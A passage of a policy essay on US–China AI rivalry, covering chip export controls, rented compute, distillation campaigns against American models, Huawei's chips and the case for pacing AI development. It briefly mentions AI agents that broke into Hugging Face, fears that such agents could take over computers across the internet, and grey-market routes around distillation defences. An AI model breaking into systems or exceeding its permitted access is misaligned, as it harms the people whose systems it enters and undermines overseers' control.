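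These contacts can survive when official ones fail. In 2016 the United States and China opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Strategic competition later derailed official work on the subject, but experts from both countries have held several rounds of unofficial talks since 2018. They met at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped host the meeting. If the governments want to cooperate again, they will have people who already know one another, which RAND considers valuable. But the scientists can't order a company to report an accident or to let an inspector into a data centre.

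## Does withholding chips and knowledge preserve a useful lead?

Officials and scientists discuss sharing a little knowledge about AI safety with China, but the United States withholds much more. The government limits sales of advanced chips to China. American AI companies refuse to serve customers there, try to stop competitors from distilling their models, and guard their research and model weights against theft.

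Withholding chips and knowledge has probably slowed Chinese AI, although a lot of American technology still reaches China. Supporters of these measures disagree about what to do with the time gained.

### The chip rules in late 2026

Washington began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has loosened and tightened the rules several times since. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, still can't sell China its advanced Blackwell chips. But in January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging sales of an older chip, the H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a seller can't send China more than half as many units of a chip as it ships to American customers. The seller must also show that the exports won't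 delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory has to check every shipment.

Beijing then kept most of these chips out. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that several big Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

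A day earlier, the bureau had restricted rented computing. Chinese companies had been renting time on Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, which the older rules allowed. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also covers customers much smaller than the leading AI developers.

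Suppliers now also need licences for most sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes for smuggling. Malaysia said its data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule's effect won't be clear before about February 2027. The bureau could still approve many applications.

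The same rule formally ended the January 2025 regulation on exporting model weights, which the government had never enforced. Limits on Chinese access to American models therefore come mostly from the companies' own terms of use, and occasionally from orders like the one that suspended Claude Fable 5 in June.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants to extend the American lead, projected that without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, it would add ten times as much. Scott Alexander cites these projections in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and notes that the bureau responsible for stopping smuggling had only about $50 million a year for its work on chips.

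*US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports that IFP also expects rented foreign computing to make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If DePue is right, the controls have serious gaps, but these companies still depend on American chips for their best work.

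ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how IFP uses compute to estimate the length of the American lead. The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how AI has improved with compute in the past, IFP thinks this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling would add a little over three months.

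By the same conversion, the new rule on rented computing would have a modest effect. If it took away a quarter of Chinese developers' compute, the American advantage would rise from 16 times to about 21 times, adding roughly six weeks to the lead. The effect would be larger if the leading Chinese developers rent more of their compute than the national average.

Epoch AI measured an average lead of seven months between 2023 and 2025, about half of what IFP's compute figures predict. IFP thinks distillation accounts for most of the difference.

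### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) said the American companies considered this a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual violation. ChinaTalk describes a larger campaign, disclosed in September, in which Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges, mainly on software engineering and other long tasks.

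On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency made the accusation in detail, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train its Kimi models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They also thought that the Chinese government probably knew about it and that distillation had narrowed the gap between American and Chinese models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

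China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation was baseless. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and pointed out that American developers had distilled Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The Associated Press's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the agency's questions.

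The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. LawAI notes that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models. But the comparison with American companies is weak, because many Chinese open-weight models come with licences that let others train on them, while Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build a competitor.

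It is much harder to say how much distillation has helped. IFP estimates that it gains China about 6.5 months. That estimate relies partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, and ChinaTalk admits that such evidence is scarce. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, the AI blogger Beren (2026) thinks people have oversold the effect. Beren accepts that training on a stronger model's answers is a very good way to start a new model on reasoning, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert thinks the February campaigns probably had a very mixed effect, and that most distillation is fairly harmless work, such as cleaning up existing data.

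The February numbers partly support the sceptics. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, yet DeepSeek and Moonshot have made stronger models. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, so DeepSeek and Moonshot may have collected more. Six and a half months is a reasonable guess with a wide margin of error.

Distillation is also more useful for catching up than for taking the lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up: finding better algorithms and data faster than its rivals, copying their innovations, or training on their models' output. Only the first could take it past the frontier. But a company that has caught up by copying needs a much smaller breakthrough of its own to go ahead, so Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent overstated the point when he said on the day of the advisory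 that because the Chinese distill American models, "they can never get ahead of us".

### Harder to copy, but still possible

The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and using software to spot attempts to extract it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has early evidence that this cut the data collected by distillers by 90% to 99%. OpenAI reports that testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Each company was measuring its own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them.

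"Transfer stations" are grey-market services that resell access to Claude through foreign computers. Some also sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning does less to protect its programming skills, because when an AI agent edits a program on a customer's computer, the customer sees every change and can test whether the program works. A Chinese developer can keep the successful attempts and train on them without seeing the reasoning.

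CNAS (2026) describes this as worrying because AI that programs well can help build better AI. It notes that MiniMax already claims one of its models helped with its own training.

Theft of a model's weights could remove a lead much faster. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for allegedly stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) cites a 2024 RAND study to argue that the leading companies aren't on track to protect themselves from a hostile government and would probably need help. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can copy most of it overnight.

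Governments have done less about AI developers' security than about chips. California's SB 53, which safety advocates supported, requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights, but a company can comply and still have weak defences.

### Do the controls help China build its own chips?

Critics argue that the controls force China to develop its own chip industry and will eventually leave America with less influence. Some of this has happened. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, expected to earn about $12 billion from them in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips before release and gave Nvidia no similar early access. Huawei's Eric Xu believes his company now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*,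 a Russian report.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of Epoch AI research, estimate that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much AI computing power as Huawei in 2026. They reach this figure by multiplying the number of chips by their performance. They estimate that Nvidia will make about six million AI chips and Huawei 1.5 million, and Huawei's best chip of 2026 is only about one-seventh as powerful as Nvidia's B300.

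Huawei's output is growing more slowly than Nvidia's. An analysis that Anthropic cited in May put Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. These figures leave out smaller Chinese chipmakers, but Xu admits that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand even in China.

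A major reason is that the controls also cover the machines that print the densest chips. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has to work without these machines and gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Somala and Bye don't expect China to build its own before 2030.

The H200 is a partial test of what would happen if Washington relaxed its export controls. American officials seem to have thought that selling this chip would reduce China's urge to make its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Instead, Beijing blocked large-scale imports and told its companies to buy Chinese chips. An H200 has about twice the computing power of Huawei's newest chip, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could do roughly 80% as much computing as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Since Beijing turned away that much compute,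 it has evidently decided to become self-sufficient whether or not America sells it chips.

The critics can reply that American policy led to that decision. ServerNews reports that Beijing began its emergency push for domestic chips after Washington banned sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip in 2025. The controls have probably sped up China's efforts, and a later offer of better chips didn't reverse that. But through 2030, China loses far more computing power from the controls than it gains from building chips sooner. The balance could change in the 2030s, when Alexander thinks China will probably solve its chip shortage.

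Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument because it wants to sell to China, and Anthropic has the opposite interest. For now, Nvidia's orders exceed what it can supply, so a chip it doesn't sell to China can go to another customer.

### The effect on the rivalry

The controls have made relations worse. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the November rule came out, The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports. Beijing has strong countermeasures available, and its truce with Washington over rare earths expires on 10 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing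 China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed the rule on American domestic politics and a power struggle between US departments.

Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days after the rule appeared, so the dispute hasn't ended cooperation. But it makes other agreements harder to reach, including the AI safety agreements that a lead is supposed to make possible.

The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece, argues that export controls are becoming less effective and don't affect China's strength in spreading AI through its economy. Its estimate that China is two to three months behind is lower than the better measurements. Its point about adoption is stronger, because a country can use a slightly older model in many factories. But adoption also needs chips, and a shortage of them forced Moonshot to turn away new subscribers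 in July.

### What a lead is for

Amodei's view of how fast to go has changed more than his reason for wanting a lead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep advancing the technology. In September 2026 he argued that the companies should use their lead to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown him what could go wrong. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet.

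Pacing wouldn't stop the training of new models. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each one safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it. His plan has three parts:

- outside evaluators work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress
- democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones that each side can verify

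Anthropic has committed itself to the first part whatever others do. The lead matters for the second part, because if American companies slow down by more than their lead and China doesn't slow at all, Chinese projects will pass them. Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible. In a follow-up essay he also backed three bills on export controls, according to the AI blogger Zvi.

Qian objects that "as large as possible" isn't a target anyone can reach. She fears that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation, and she examines two Chinese advantages cited to support it. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the chips China lacks. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.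 She concludes that neither advantage would let China overtake during a period of pacing.

In May Anthropic, Amodei's company, set a goal of a 12- to 24-month lead. Amodei writes that slowing down enough to gain "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. If China kept going at full speed, the Americans would need a lead at least that long to slow down that much without falling behind, and their present lead of four to eight months would not be enough. But neither Anthropic nor Amodei has promised to start slowing down once the lead reaches 12 months, so Qian's objection stands.

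Not everyone who wants a longer lead wants to use it to slow down. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend extending the lead to gain time and bargaining power, but they aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. On that view, the US should never give up any of its lead by slowing down.

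### Would China keep going at the same speed?

In his calculation, Amodei assumes that China's progress doesn't depend on America's. ChinaTalk argues that it does, because Chinese developers distill American models, use methods that American companies have already proved, and buy training tasks months later at a lower price. It estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

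Suppose American companies kept developing AI at full speed but held each new model for an extra six months of safety testing. Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer for models to distill. The gap between the best public American and Chinese models might shrink for a while, but the gap including unreleased models would stay about the same or widen. The American companies would lose some sales, though not all of them to Chinese companies.

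Limiting the companies' compute or their use of AI in research is riskier, because it slows progress itself. ChinaTalk expects this would cause America to lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it, because Chinese developers who follow American advances would slow down too. That effect weakens as China catches up, and would end if China drew level. If Chinese developers are as independent as Beren believes, they would slow down much less.

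### Forethought's estimate

Parrack thinks the United States can afford pacing because its main advantage is in compute. The country has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Other comparisons give different numbers because they count different things:

| What the comparison covers | American advantage | Source |
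|---|---|---|
| All AI compute in each country | 9 times | Parrack |
| One leading company in each country | 3.5 times | Parrack |
| Top developers, including rented compute | 16 times | ChinaTalk, citing IFP |
| Compute added in 2026, with smuggling | 10 times | Astral Codex Ten, citing IFP |
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's in 2026 | 25 times | Somala and Bye |

A company with 3.5 times the compute can't do research 3.5 times as fast. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and extra AI researchers may duplicate one another's work. Parrack estimates that the American company would work about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. That is close to a square-root relation:

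relative research speed ≈ √(relative compute) = √3.5 ≈ 1.9

The American company could therefore match its rival's speed with 29% of its compute (1/3.5) and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. If it used twice as much compute for research as its rival, it would need 57% of its supply and work about 1.4 times as fast. Its lead would then grow by roughly five months' worth of Chinese progress each year. If it paused for three months and then returned to full speed, it would regain the lead it had lost in about three and a half months.

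Compute also runs finished models. If China put half its compute into research and one American company matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. Parrack suggests the extra compute could run several AI defenders for each AI attacker China used.

He adds that pacing may slow development less than people expect. OpenAI has lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and has had to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. A company that moved more steadily might avoid some of these problems.

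The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that faster research produces a longer lead. American companies had more compute than Chinese companies from 2023 through 2025, but their lead did not grow steadily. The most likely explanation is that Chinese companies copied their work. If so, spare compute adds little to the lead unless American companies also protect their models and methods. Parrack accepts this, and counts time to improve security as one of the main benefits of pacing.

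He also considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If four equal Chinese companies merged their research, they would have slightly more compute than the single American leader in his example, and the speed advantage would disappear. The US government could respond by letting American companies pool theirs, but antitrust law makes that difficult.

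Export controls might also fail during the slowdown. Alexander cites an IFP projection in which large sales of advanced chips would reduce America's advantage in new compute to about twofold. If the national advantage fell from ninefold to twofold and the leading American company's advantage over its rival fell in proportion, that company would have 0.78 times its rival's compute and would work about 12% more slowly. Anyone who wants pacing therefore has a strong reason to want the chip controls to hold.

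Finally, the United States might misjudge the gap and fall behind. More compute would help it catch up, as in the example of the three-month pause. But that example assumes equally capable AI on both sides, and a Chinese company with a better model could use it to speed up its research. Regular tests of Chinese models would reduce this danger, though they can't reveal what a company has kept private.

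### What safety rules cost

Most proposed safety rules would slow companies much less than pacing would. Alexander considered laws such as California's SB 53, which require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and report incidents, and proposals to require tests for catastrophic abilities. He estimated that the testing might cost a company $25 million, while training a model like GPT-6 might cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People who had worked at AI companies told him that staff time and delays would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. He allowed another 1% for the next set of rules, such as outside audits. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold.

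Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. By that measure, a 2% increase in costs from the rules would shorten the lead by about three to six days, while smuggling that reduced the advantage from 31 times to ten would shorten it by six months to a year. Even if his estimate for the rules were ten times too low, they would still matter much less than the chips. Rules that made companies wait months before each release would shorten the lead more, but his estimate doesn't cover them.

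Alexander also points out that some people who oppose safety rules because of China support selling it advanced chips. Their position makes sense only if they think the sales would strengthen America in some other way, such as by keeping China dependent on American chips. Beijing's refusal of the H200 makes such dependence less likely.

Neither government wants to slow down. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and Trump has said he doesn't want to work with Xi on governing AI. The chip controls also give China reason to suspect that calls for a slower pace are meant to hold it back, since Amodei and others openly want to widen the lead before negotiating. A longer lead might eventually make China more willing to bargain, but so far Beijing has responded to tighter controls by threatening to retaliate, and has agreed to little more than a channel for warnings.
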